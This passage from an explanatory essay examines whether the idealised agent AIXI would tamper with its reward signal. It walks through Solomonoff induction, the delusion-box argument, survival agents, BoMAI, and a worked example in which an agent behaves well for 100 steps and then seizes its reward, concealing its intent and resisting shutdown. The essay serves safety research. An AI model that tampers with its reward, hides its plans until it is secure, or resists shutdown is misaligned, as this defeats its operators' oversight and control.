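# Would AIXI hack its own reward or try to win games, and what does it mean for a program to want something?

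## What AIXI computes and how the dispute about it began

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent. It acts on an environment, receives an observation and a reward number, and picks each action to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in a report of March 2000. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives a longer account, with the formula and a reduced version that a computer could run in principle. AIXI starts with no information about its environment. It considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but theorists use AIXI as a precise reference point for what an agent would do with unlimited computing time.

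In September 2022 a user of an online forum asked why anyone is sure that AI will "want" something. The user expected AI to surpass people at reasoning, and to do great harm by accident if asked for something drastic, but saw no reason why it would develop a drive to do anything unasked. Two commenters then argued about AIXI. The first said that, with enough information, AIXI would have good simulations of reality among its hypotheses and would test every possible sequence of actions in them. If the best sequence involved hacking some robots and breaking in to where its reward button is, AIXI would do that, just as it would win at chess if winning were rewarded. The second replied that AIXI is an algorithm that uses programs to predict its input, and that it forms no plans and neither wants nor needs anything. The first answered that this described Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction,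 and that AIXI is the version that maximises reward.

Part of this quarrel has a definite answer, because AIXI has a definition.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

In each cycle of Hutter's model, an agent outputs an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The observation might be an image from a video camera, and the reward can be as crude as 1 for good and 0 for bad. Hutter assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, that rewards lie between zero and some maximum, and that the agent runs for a finite number of cycles, *m*.

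The agent and its environment are both Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The arrangement is symmetrical except for the reward. Hutter's reason for this exception is that people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate to it what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round".

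An agent that knew its environment's program could find the best policy (the rule that maps what it has seen to what it does) by trying every policy against the program and keeping the one with the largest total reward. Hutter remarks that assuming the agent knows the program trivialises everything. In any interesting case, the agent does not know the program and has only its percepts so far to go on.

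### Prediction without knowledge: Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, had worked out in the 1960s how to predict under that kind of ignorance. Suppose that bits arrive one at a time, and that the only assumption is that some program generates them. Take a universal computer, which can run any program, and feed it random bits by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior of a string *x* is the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*. A given program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the prior is a sum of such weights:

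$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal computer, ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, and *x*\* means *x* followed by anything. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this approach to Ockham's principle of selecting the simplest hypothesis and Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits. Solomonoff's prior keeps all the hypotheses that fit and gives the simpler ones more weight.

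The probability that the next bit is 1 is the combined weight of the programs that predict a 1, divided by the total weight of all the programs that the data have not contradicted. Suppose the data so far are 01010 and only two programs remain, a 10-bit program that alternates forever and a 15-bit program that prints 01010 and then only zeros. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability of a 1 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is a 0 instead, the alternating program is ruled out permanently.

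The method learns fast. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million ones in a row have low complexity, while a random string has no description shorter than itself. The predictor's error at each step is the probability it failed to give to the bit that actually came. Hutter shows that for a sequence of complexity *K*, the squares of these errors add up to at most ½ ln 2 × *K* over the whole infinite future. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the limit is about 35. Each step on which the predictor gives the true bit a probability of ½ or less adds at least ¼ to the sum, so there can be at most 138 such steps, however long the sequence runs.

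Solomonoff induction chooses nothing. Its forecasts have no effect on what arrives next, and the procedure ranks no bit above another except by likelihood.

### The AIXI formula

AIXI puts this predictor inside a planner. The candidate programs now read the agent's actions and print percepts, rewards included, and around them Hutter adds a layer of choice. The name records the construction: XI is the Greek letter ξ, Hutter's symbol for the weighted mix of programs. In cycle *k* the agent's action is

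$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *q* for a program that might be the environment. The formula is easiest to read from the inside, which means from the right.

The last sum runs over every program that reads the actions from cycle 1 to cycle *m* and prints exactly the percepts listed beside them. The actions and percepts before cycle *k* are fixed because they have already happened, while those from cycle *k* onwards are one imagined continuation among many. Each program contributes a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and the total measures how plausible that continuation is. To get a probability, one would divide this total by the total weight of all the programs that fit the past.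 Hutter omits the division because the divisor is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cannot change which action comes out best.

The square bracket holds the sum of the rewards along the imagined continuation. The programs print these rewards as part of the percepts, and AIXI has no other way to judge whether a future is good.

The remaining symbols alternate between averaging and maximising, a pattern computer scientists call expectimax. The calculation starts at the final cycle. For each action the agent might take there, it averages the total reward over the percepts that could follow, then keeps the action with the best average. It then steps back one cycle and repeats, using the values just found, until it reaches the present. It averages over percepts because the environment determines them, and maximises over actions because the agent chooses them. Because the two operations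 alternate, a later action can depend on the percepts that precede it, so AIXI compares whole policies rather than fixed lists of moves. With two possible actions and four possible percepts per cycle, a ten-cycle plan has about a billion branches.

The "arg max" at the far left picks the action with the highest value. AIXI performs that action, receives a real percept, discards the programs that predicted it wrongly, and repeats the calculation for the next cycle.

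In Hutter's paper, the agent's horizon, the number of future steps of reward that it counts, can be either what is left of a fixed lifetime or a window of constant length that moves along with the agent. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) also covers an agent with an infinite horizon that discounts later rewards, and it replaces the individual programs with a broad class of probabilistic environments, but the logic of the formula stays the same.

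The formula settles the factual part of the forum quarrel. The commenter who called AIXI a predictor of its input was describing Solomonoff induction. Removing the bracket of rewards and every maximum from the formula leaves a predictor that takes actions as an additional input. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents AIXI as Solomonoff's theory combined with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the mix of programs as a "world model" that AIXI uses for planning. Hutter had already written that the alternating sums and maxima amount to abstract planning when the horizon is longer than one step, and that active problems such as playing games cannot be reduced to prediction.

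The same commenter also denied that AIXI learns or that it has a reward function. The second denial has some merit, because AIXI contains no rule of its own that assigns rewards to states of the world. The reward comes from outside as part of the percept, and the programs in the mix have to predict it along with everything else. But the formula does maximise the sum of these rewards, which is all the argument about the button requires.

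### Two programs and a button

A small example shows how the formula can lead an agent to press a reward button. Suppose AIXI can either work at its task or press a button on the apparatus that delivers its rewards. It has never pressed the button. Two programs fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their raw weights are in a ratio of four to one, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. Under both programs, working gives a reward of 0.6 per step. Pressing the button gives a reward of 0 under the 10-bit program and 1 under the 12-bit program, so a single press would reveal which program is true.

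Over a single step, pressing has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, against 0.6 for working. But pressing also shows AIXI whether the button gives reward. If it does, which has probability 0.2, AIXI presses it for all the remaining steps and gets 1 each time; otherwise it goes back to work and gets 0.6 each time. The expected reward for each later step is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Over *m* steps, the expected total is 0.2 + 0.68(*m* − 1) for pressing first and 0.6*m* for working throughout.

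| Steps counted (*m*) | Working throughout | Pressing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 7 | 4.20 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 12.00 | 13.12 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 67.52 |

The two tie at a horizon of six steps, and pressing is better at any longer horizon. Delaying the press does not help, because each step of work before it replaces a step worth 0.68 with one worth 0.6.

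This calculation has no term for curiosity or for a preference for pressing buttons. The first press raises expected reward because the later maxima let AIXI choose its next actions based on the result. Solomonoff induction with the same two programs would predict a 0.2 chance that a press is rewarded, but it would not choose an action.

The weights matter as much as the horizon. If the program in which the button gives reward is *d* bits longer than the other program, pressing first is better only when *m* exceeds 1.5 × 2ᵈ. A difference of two bits gives the threshold of six steps, ten bits raise it to 1,536, and twenty raise it to about 1.6 million. Whether AIXI tries the button therefore depends on how many more bits it takes to describe a world where the button gives reward, and the example assumes an answer. It also assumes that a press does no damage and that AIXI has only two hypotheses,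 whereas the real formula has infinitely many.

A program's length also depends on the choice of universal computer, which sets the language the program is written in. Hutter treated this dependence as slight because changing the computer alters lengths by at most an additive constant, but in the example a constant of a few bits decides what AIXI does. The choice of computer also affects the universal prior, which Hutter and Shane Legg used in a proposed measure of intelligence. The measure scores an agent by the reward it earns across all computable environments, each weighted by the prior, and AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own.

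According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, an agent that acts on a universal prior does not explore enough to correct the prior's bias, so it keeps that bias indefinitely. In the button example, AIXI with a moving horizon of five steps will work in every cycle. It learns nothing about the button from this work, so the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however long it runs, even though its predictions about its work may be perfect. A starker case is the "dogmatic prior", which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes from Jan Leike and Hutter. Under this prior, the agent begins with a strong belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever. It is therefore somewhat misleading to speak of what AIXI would do, because there is one AIXI for every universal prior, and they need not behave alike.

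### Uncomputability and AIXItl

No computer can calculate AIXI's innermost sum exactly, although the branching tree of actions and percepts is finite, if enormous. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approach the sum from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never be sure how close it is. Hutter adds that the convergence is too slow to be of direct practical use.

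To get around this, Hutter constructed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that limits programs to length *l* and computing time *t* per cycle. Its programs are candidate policies, whereas those in AIXI's sum are candidate environments. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, as AIXI measures it, and in each cycle AIXItl performs the action with the highest estimate. A program could always win by overestimating its reward, so before the first cycle AIXItl searches all possible proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate.

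Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well, judged by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. AIXItl needs computing time on the order of *t* × 2ˡ per cycle. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2ˡ is around 10³⁰, and the initial search through proofs takes even longer.

AIXItl may behave differently from AIXI, because it credits a policy only with reward that it can prove. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a forum post, describes an input sequence built from cryptographic hashes (scrambled codes that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse) on which AIXI should choose well most of the time, while AIXItl may never learn the pattern. The post presents the claim about AIXI as an intuition and does not prove it.

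Cruder approximations do run on real machines. Hutter reports that one of them, published in 2011 by Joel Veness and colleagues, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Such programs show that weighing hypotheses and planning for reward can work on a small scale. They don't show whether the full AIXI would tamper with its reward, because games such as tic-tac-toe give a program no way to do so.

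### Two separate questions

The commenters of 2022 were arguing about two questions. The first was what AIXI would do, which depends on the formula, the prior, the horizon and the agent's environment. People can work on this question without any view about minds. It was already open in 2003, when Hutter wrote that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback in some settings. He thought it would probably resist doing so if its rewards served its survival.

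The other question was whether doing such a thing would count as wanting the reward. Two people could agree about every action AIXI takes and still disagree about this, because one thinks wanting is a matter of how a system behaves and the other thinks it requires something more. The commenter who said that AIXI wants nothing was wrong about what AIXI computes, but it does not follow that AIXI wants something. A procedure that maximises a sum is still a fixed procedure, and the formula does not settle whether such a procedure can have wants.

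## The view that AIXI would take over its reward signal

The argument that AIXI would take over its reward button starts from how designers use reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a three-step plan for getting useful work out of a learning agent. The designers build a signal that expresses their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, and then make sure that doing the task brings more reward than the agent could get in any other way.

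The plan fails at the last step if the agent becomes powerful enough. A reward signal must pass through something physical, such as a button, a cable or a location in a computer's memory. An agent that controls this apparatus can receive the maximum reward at every step without doing the task, and doing the task could not earn it more. Cohen and colleagues describe such "reward hijacking" as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". It is more often called reward tampering or, in older texts, wireheading.

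### What the formula counts

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two quantities that are normally equal. The inner reward is the score that a principal, the person or mechanism judging the agent, gives to the state of the world. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, which may have been changed along the way. If the agent alters its sensor to always report 1, the observed reward is 1 whatever the inner reward is.

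The bracket in AIXI's formula contains only observed rewards. Suppose the people judging AIXI are delighted in one future and horrified in another, but its reward input is 1 in both. AIXI assigns both futures the same value, so it steers towards whichever it can bring about more reliably.

AIXI would also have to learn that its reward comes through an apparatus it could control. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that it would. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, and one of them is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI "would find that policy and execute it". This argument goes further than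 Hutter's cautious remarks of 2003.

By definition, AIXI would take over its reward signal if the true program outweighs the others in its predictions, a takeover is possible in its circumstances, and its horizon is long enough to make the effort worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues do not prove that the true program will outweigh the others.

Guarding the reward apparatus does not remove the agent's incentive to take it over. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, describes a case in which programmers press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. They hope that AIXI will work out what they want. But controlling the button yields even more reward, so AIXI will try to do that, and it may behave well in training and seize the button only after deployment.

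The programmers could instead build the button into the agent, as a sealed unit that watches events and issues rewards. The unit might be intelligent enough to judge what rewards people would want to give, and might punish any attempt to modify it. *Embedded Agency* concludes that an agent that understood its situation would still have a reason to take control. The punishments would deter the agent only while the unit could detect and defeat its attempts, and the designers want a safeguard that works even when the agent is more capable than the unit.

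### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the argument mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They took an agent modelled closely on AIXI and placed a device called the delusion box between it and its environment. Everything the environment sends passes through the box before the agent receives it.

The agent controls the box through its actions, each of which combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a program for the box to run on the next observation. At the start, the box runs a program that changes nothing. The box represents any way a real agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

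Since the reward is part of what passes through, the agent can program the box to replace it with 1, the highest possible value. It does not know at first that there is a box, and has only a probability *P* that one exists. Let *r̄* be the reward per step that it expects without using the box. Ring and Orseau compare the two options under assumptions that favour leaving the box alone:

- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists. They count nothing for the case in which it does not, so the value is at least *P*.
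- If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets *r̄* when the box exists. When there is no box, they credit it with a perfect 1. The value is therefore at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*).

Using the box is certainly better once the first value exceeds the second:

$$P > P\bar r + (1-P) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(2-\bar r) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work will use the box once it thinks the box is more than 2/3 likely to exist, if not sooner. This threshold rises to about 0.91 for an agent that expects 0.9 per step, and to about 0.99 for one that expects 0.99.

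These thresholds are upper limits, and an agent may well switch at a lower probability. In the example of the two programs and the button, the threshold would be about 0.71, but with a long enough horizon AIXI pressed the button when the probability was only 0.2.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for *P* to be as high as the argument needs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which restates their reasoning, adds that exploration can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1, and the condition then holds for every *r̄* below 1. It also points out that any agent that plans for reward in the same way has the same incentive, whether or not its prior is the universal prior that AIXI uses.

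### Agents with other aims

An obvious remedy is to give the agent something other than reward to maximise. Ring and Orseau tested this idea by comparing four agents with the same planner and kind of prior. The agents differ only in what they score and which future steps count.

| Agent | What it scores | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number it receives | The next *m* steps, equally |
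| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, judged by its observations | All steps, but each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next input | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as much as possible of the prior weight on environments | Only the step *m* steps ahead |

The goal-seeking agent uses the box too. It judges success by its observations, so it can program the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Suppose that reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and that the box could display success in three. The agent will use the box by the time the probability that this will work exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. It accepts such low odds of faking success because it values speed so highly.

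The prediction-seeking agent can use the delusion box to give itself an input that it can always predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes about *n* errors in learning an environment with a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The set of all environments with a delusion box weighs more than any single member, so the agent learns that it has a box before it learns the details of its own world. If the set has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the true environment 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent discovers the box after about 20 errors, while learning the true environment would take about 1,000. Once it knows about the box, it can program the box to print a predictable sequence and avoid the remaining errors.

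Ring and Orseau compare using the box to human drug use, and they find the comparison closer for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents than for the reward-seeking one. The first two have to replace what they observe, which blinds them to the world. The reward-seeking agent needs to change only one number, its reward, so it can go on observing and reasoning as well as before. This makes it the most capable of the three after tampering.

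The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. It benefits from observations that contradict its hypotheses, and it learns nothing new about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. At most it can establish that it lives in some world with a box, and it needs unaltered observations to find out which one. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal agent of this kind "will not consistently use the delusion box", though it might use it occasionally, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

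*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds two conditions. The programs in the box must be unable to produce all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent must be unable to predict its environment. Otherwise the box might supply unlimited unpredictable observations. Aslanides (2016) observed this kind of failure without a delusion box. The thesis, *AIXIJS*, includes software that runs small versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. Two agents that sought improbable observations fixated on a source of noise and did not explore their maze. A third, whose score depended only on how much it learned about its hypotheses, explored normally.

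Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it would at least remain interested in the world. Such an agent avoids the delusion box, but its goal doesn't refer to any task people might want done, so it doesn't solve the problem for which designers introduced reward.

### An agent that can lose its code

So far, the agents risk nothing by using the box. Their code sits outside the environment, as in Hutter's original model, so nothing in the environment can damage it. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), lets the agent modify its own code and lets the environment read that code. The agent is then mortal in a limited sense, since it could turn itself into something that no longer maximises its original utility.

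In the second half of their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. The code is now part of the world, and an infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever version is there. They define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise, and argue that the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like it.

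The argument depends on restrictive conditions. The code has only two possible versions, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. Everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, fits into the part of the observation that is not the reward number, so the agent loses no information by overwriting that number. The agent is also the optimal, non-learning version, which already knows its environment.

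Under these conditions, an agent whose code is intact always programs the box to give it a reward of 1. If the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives 1 exactly when its code has survived, which is also how the survival agent scores, so the two agents make the same choices. The task that the reward was supposed to encourage now affects decisions only where doing it helps to keep the code intact.

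Ring and Orseau believe that the result applies more generally. They say that reward-seeking agents in the real world can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and that a learning agent should do so in the limit. They do not prove either claim, and they call their results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* likewise notes that the arguments for the first three agents are formally written but not complete proofs.

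The argument depends largely on there being only two versions of the code. If the reward-seeking agent could also become a faster planner that kept the box at 1, it would still receive full reward after the change, whereas the survival agent would score 0. A reward-seeking agent with many possible successors would have reason to protect its future reward, but not necessarily its exact code.

The other agents respond to mortality in different ways. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach one. A prediction-seeking agent must watch the world to stay safe, but watching brings prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code to keep choosing well, but survival alone gives it no knowledge, so it does not behave just like the survival agent.

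### A tampering tile in a maze

Aslanides used the AIXIjs software to build a demonstration of reward tampering. The agent moves through a gridworld, a maze made of square tiles, and can sense only whether the adjacent tiles are walls. It receives a small penalty for each move. A dispenser tile somewhere in the maze gives a large reward with a fixed probability, and the agent can recognise it only by standing on it and seeing what reward it receives.

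One other tile lets the agent modify its own sensors. After the agent steps on it, every percept carries the largest whole number that the programming language can safely represent, roughly 10¹⁶. The agent is a much simplified version of AIXI that weighs a limited set of possible environments and plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures.

At first the agent explored normally, looking for the dispenser. When the self-modification tile was within six steps, the agent stopped searching and made what Aslanides calls a "bee-line" for the tile. After that, every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful again.

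In the demonstration, a planner takes a route to tampering that its programmer had placed in the maze. The agent turned towards the tile before it had ever stepped on it, which suggests that its models already included the tile's effect. In the main set-up of the thesis, the agent knows the maze's layout and rules in advance and is uncertain only about the dispenser's location. AIXI would have to do the harder part by itself, which is to infer from its percepts that some apparatus produces its rewards and then work out which actions would alter that apparatus.

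The size of the payoff also makes the choice unusually easy. With a payoff of 10¹⁶, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the tile works is worth about 10,000 per step. Hutter's AIXI has a fixed maximum reward, so an agent that already earns half the maximum can at most double its reward by tampering. It must therefore consider how likely tampering is to work, as Ring and Orseau's threshold requires. The maze confirms what the formula already implied, that a reward maximiser will tamper if it knows a good way to do so. An agent that discovered such a way unaided would be much stronger evidence for the view.

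### Why tampering would lead to deception

A maze has no operator who might object, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers AI systems that people train with rewards. It compares this to training a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by giving it fish, but the adult grizzly understands its own strength, takes the fish out of the trainer's hands, and has no further reason to perform.

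For an AI system, the equivalent of the fish is a number in computer memory that was high each time the system pleased its trainers. A system that understood how its training worked could conclude that it only needed to change the number directly. It would then receive the maximum reward at every step, including steps on which it could not have satisfied any request. Bengio and colleagues call tampering "a uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously". Their claim that it is optimal relies on assumptions they describe as mild, taken from a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne.

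They also argue that the agent would have to act to keep the reward coming. Operators who noticed the tampering might turn the computer off. An agent that adds up expected reward over the whole future therefore has a reason to prevent a shutdown and to secure electricity and spare parts, which could mean controlling much of the economy. Until it has a workable plan for this, its best course is to hide its intentions and gather power. The agent has these incentives even if it has never tampered before, because it could tamper later.

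A small calculation shows how maximising reward can lead to deception, even if the agent has no separate preference for deceiving people. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by honest work. If it tampers with its reward now, there is a 50% chance that its operators shut it down at once and it earns nothing more. Otherwise, it earns 1 per step. If it instead behaves well for 100 steps while it prepares, its chance of success rises to 95%.

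| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Tamper now | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |
| Work honestly throughout | 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 |
| Work for 100 steps, then tamper | 60 + 0.95 × 900 = 915 |

The agent waits for the first 100 steps, doing the same good work that an honest agent would do, so its operators get no warning from its record.

On the same figures, if tampering could never have more than a 60% chance of success, AIXI would work throughout, because that would give it the most expected reward. The view that AIXI would seize its reward therefore depends partly on how secure the reward channel is. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this security will hold against more capable systems. They compare present safety methods to a cage built around a bear cub when nobody has seen the adult bear.

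Bengio and colleagues also say that the agent must be intelligent enough to foresee that an action it has never tried would work, and must have the means to carry out its plan. They do not think that the AI systems of 2025 could overpower humanity. It is also uncertain whether a trained system aims at reward at all. AIXI does, so this part of the argument applies more securely to AIXI than to the systems they wrote it for.

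Cohen and colleagues tried to design an agent that the argument would not apply to. Their variant of AIXI, called BoMAI, maximises reward only within the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI can't affect anything outside until the episode is over, so power over the outside world can't increase the reward it maximises. They show that BoMAI eventually learns this, under a formal assumption that they also examine empirically.

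Like other idealised agents of its kind, BoMAI cannot be run in practice, but its design shows that a takeover requires both a horizon that extends beyond the room and a way for events outside to affect the reward. The result concerns only power over the outside world. Inside the room, the operator still reads BoMAI's messages and types in its rewards.

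## The view that AIXI might never reach for its reward button

One can accept AIXI's mathematics and still doubt that it would take over its reward signal. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it will leave the signal alone if it expects an attempt to fail or end badly. Hutter himself raised one of the earliest doubts of this kind.

### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

In 2003 Hutter discussed robots that learn from reward in the real world. A robot with failing hardware earns less reward, so an agent that maximises reward will try to keep its body in order. But it may not have time to learn how, because a robot can work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop, earning zero reward from then on. Hutter concluded that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive, like animals' reflexes.

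Hutter then distinguished two situations in which an agent might tamper with its rewards. If people hand out the rewards, a sufficiently intelligent agent may get more by manipulating or threatening them, which Hutter called a general sociological problem and not a fault of AIXI in particular. If there is nobody to manipulate, for example because the rewards serve a survival function, AIXI may hack directly into its reward feedback. He added, only about this second situation, that AIXI "will probably resist this kind of manipulation". He reasoned that tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and compared AIXI to most people, who avoid hard drugs because of the consequences.

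So the remark is narrower than a prediction that AIXI would leave its reward alone. It doesn't cover the usual example, a button that people press when they are pleased.

The argument also has a gap, since AIXI's formula counts only reward, and survival matters just because a dead agent gets none. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and gets 0.6 reward per step by honest work. Tampering that brings 1 per step is the better choice unless it shortens AIXI's remaining life by at least 40%, to 600 steps or fewer. The comparison with drugs is also doubtful, because drugs damage the user's judgement. Ring and Orseau described an agent that altered only its reward number and still reasoned as well as before.

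Hutter returned to the question in 2012, imagining a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. Its reward combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. On whether it would hack its reward system, he wrote, "Likely no, since long-term reward would be small (death)". This version closes the gap by framing the argument in terms of reward, but it still assumes that tampering leads to an early death. Hutter also referred readers to Ring and Orseau, who argue the opposite, and said that the answers probably depend on how people raise the robot.

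Hutter's later work leans the other way. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which he co-wrote, describes agents trained by reward as "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor", and he also worked with Cohen and colleagues on the paper that called reward hijacking correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. A textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also covers the safety of general AI. An online thread, *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, includes a condensed transcript of a talk in which he says that agents may tamper with their rewards or observations. He again brings up drugs, which he used in 2003 as a reason to expect restraint and uses in the talk to describe what goes wrong. A participant in the thread reports that Hutter also conjectured that a tampering agent would go on preserving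 itself and acquiring resources, and invited students to prove or disprove it.

### Why AIXI may stop exploring

Even if tampering were safe and increased its reward, AIXI would have to find that out. It tries an unfamiliar action only if it expects the information to gain it more reward than it loses by trying. *From AGI to ASI* contrasts this with agents that get a bonus for novelty, and notes that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment.

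Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would do well in the long run in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key step in his proof was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. If it stops too early, it can settle on an inferior policy and never discover a better one.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* defines two standards. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent plays optimally in the limit in every environment in a class, so it must eventually stop exploring. A weakly optimal agent may explore forever, but less and less often. For deterministic computable environments, no computable agent meets either standard, and no agent of any kind meets the strong one under any reasonable way of discounting future rewards. Some uncomputable agents meet the weak one, but only for certain discount functions. AIXI's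 failure is therefore partly due to the difficulty of the task, but an agent that kept exploring could do better.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains that after AIXI stops exploring, it still comes to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. The AIXI with a five-step horizon in the earlier button example, for instance, never learned what pressing the button would do.

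### A longer program and a risk of ruin

In the earlier example of two programs and a button, the program in which the button gives reward was only two bits longer than the other. This assumption favors pressing the button, since a world in which one particular action captures the reward may take much longer to describe. If the difference is ten bits, AIXI gives the button program a probability of 1/1025, and pressing the button is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than 1,536 steps.

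A long enough horizon still overcomes this, but a small risk of disaster can change the answer at every horizon. Add a third program, in which working also pays 0.6 per step but pressing the button even once brings zero reward forever, perhaps because it breaks the apparatus. Let *p* be the probability of the button program and *h* the probability of this ruin program. After a press, AIXI gains 0.4 per step compared with working if the button program is true, and loses 0.6 per step if the ruin program is true. The expected change for each later step is

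$$0.4\,p-0.6\,h$$

This is negative whenever *h* is more than two thirds of *p*. If the button program has a probability of about 1/1025, a 1 in 1,500 chance of ruin makes pressing the button a bad choice, however far ahead AIXI looks. In the table, the button program is always ten bits longer than its original rival, and the length of the ruin program varies.

| Length of the ruin program | Pressing pays if the horizon exceeds |
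|---|---|
| No such program | 1,536 steps |
| 3 bits longer than the button program | 1,890 steps |
| 2 bits longer | 2,457 steps |
| 1 bit longer | 6,144 steps |
| Same length | Never |

The effect is stronger when AIXI already gets high reward without tampering. If it gets 0.9 per step, tampering can add only 0.1 per step but could lose it the whole 0.9, so a risk of ruin one ninth as likely as success is enough to deter it.

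These figures apply to an AIXI with no other evidence about the button. AIXI might learn a lot about the button without touching it, by watching a technician test the apparatus or by reading the manual. Such observations could rule out the ruin program or make the button program almost certain. The doubt is therefore stronger for an AIXI that sees little of its surroundings than for one with cameras and an internet connection.

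### A prior that makes AIXI obey

The dogmatic prior takes the ruin program to an extreme. Jan Leike and Hutter construct it in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and they chose the name because the fear of "going to hell" makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal mix of environments, ξ, and any computable policy π. Leike and Hutter define an additional environment, ν, that produces the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, the reward drops to zero and stays there. They then combine the two:

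$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

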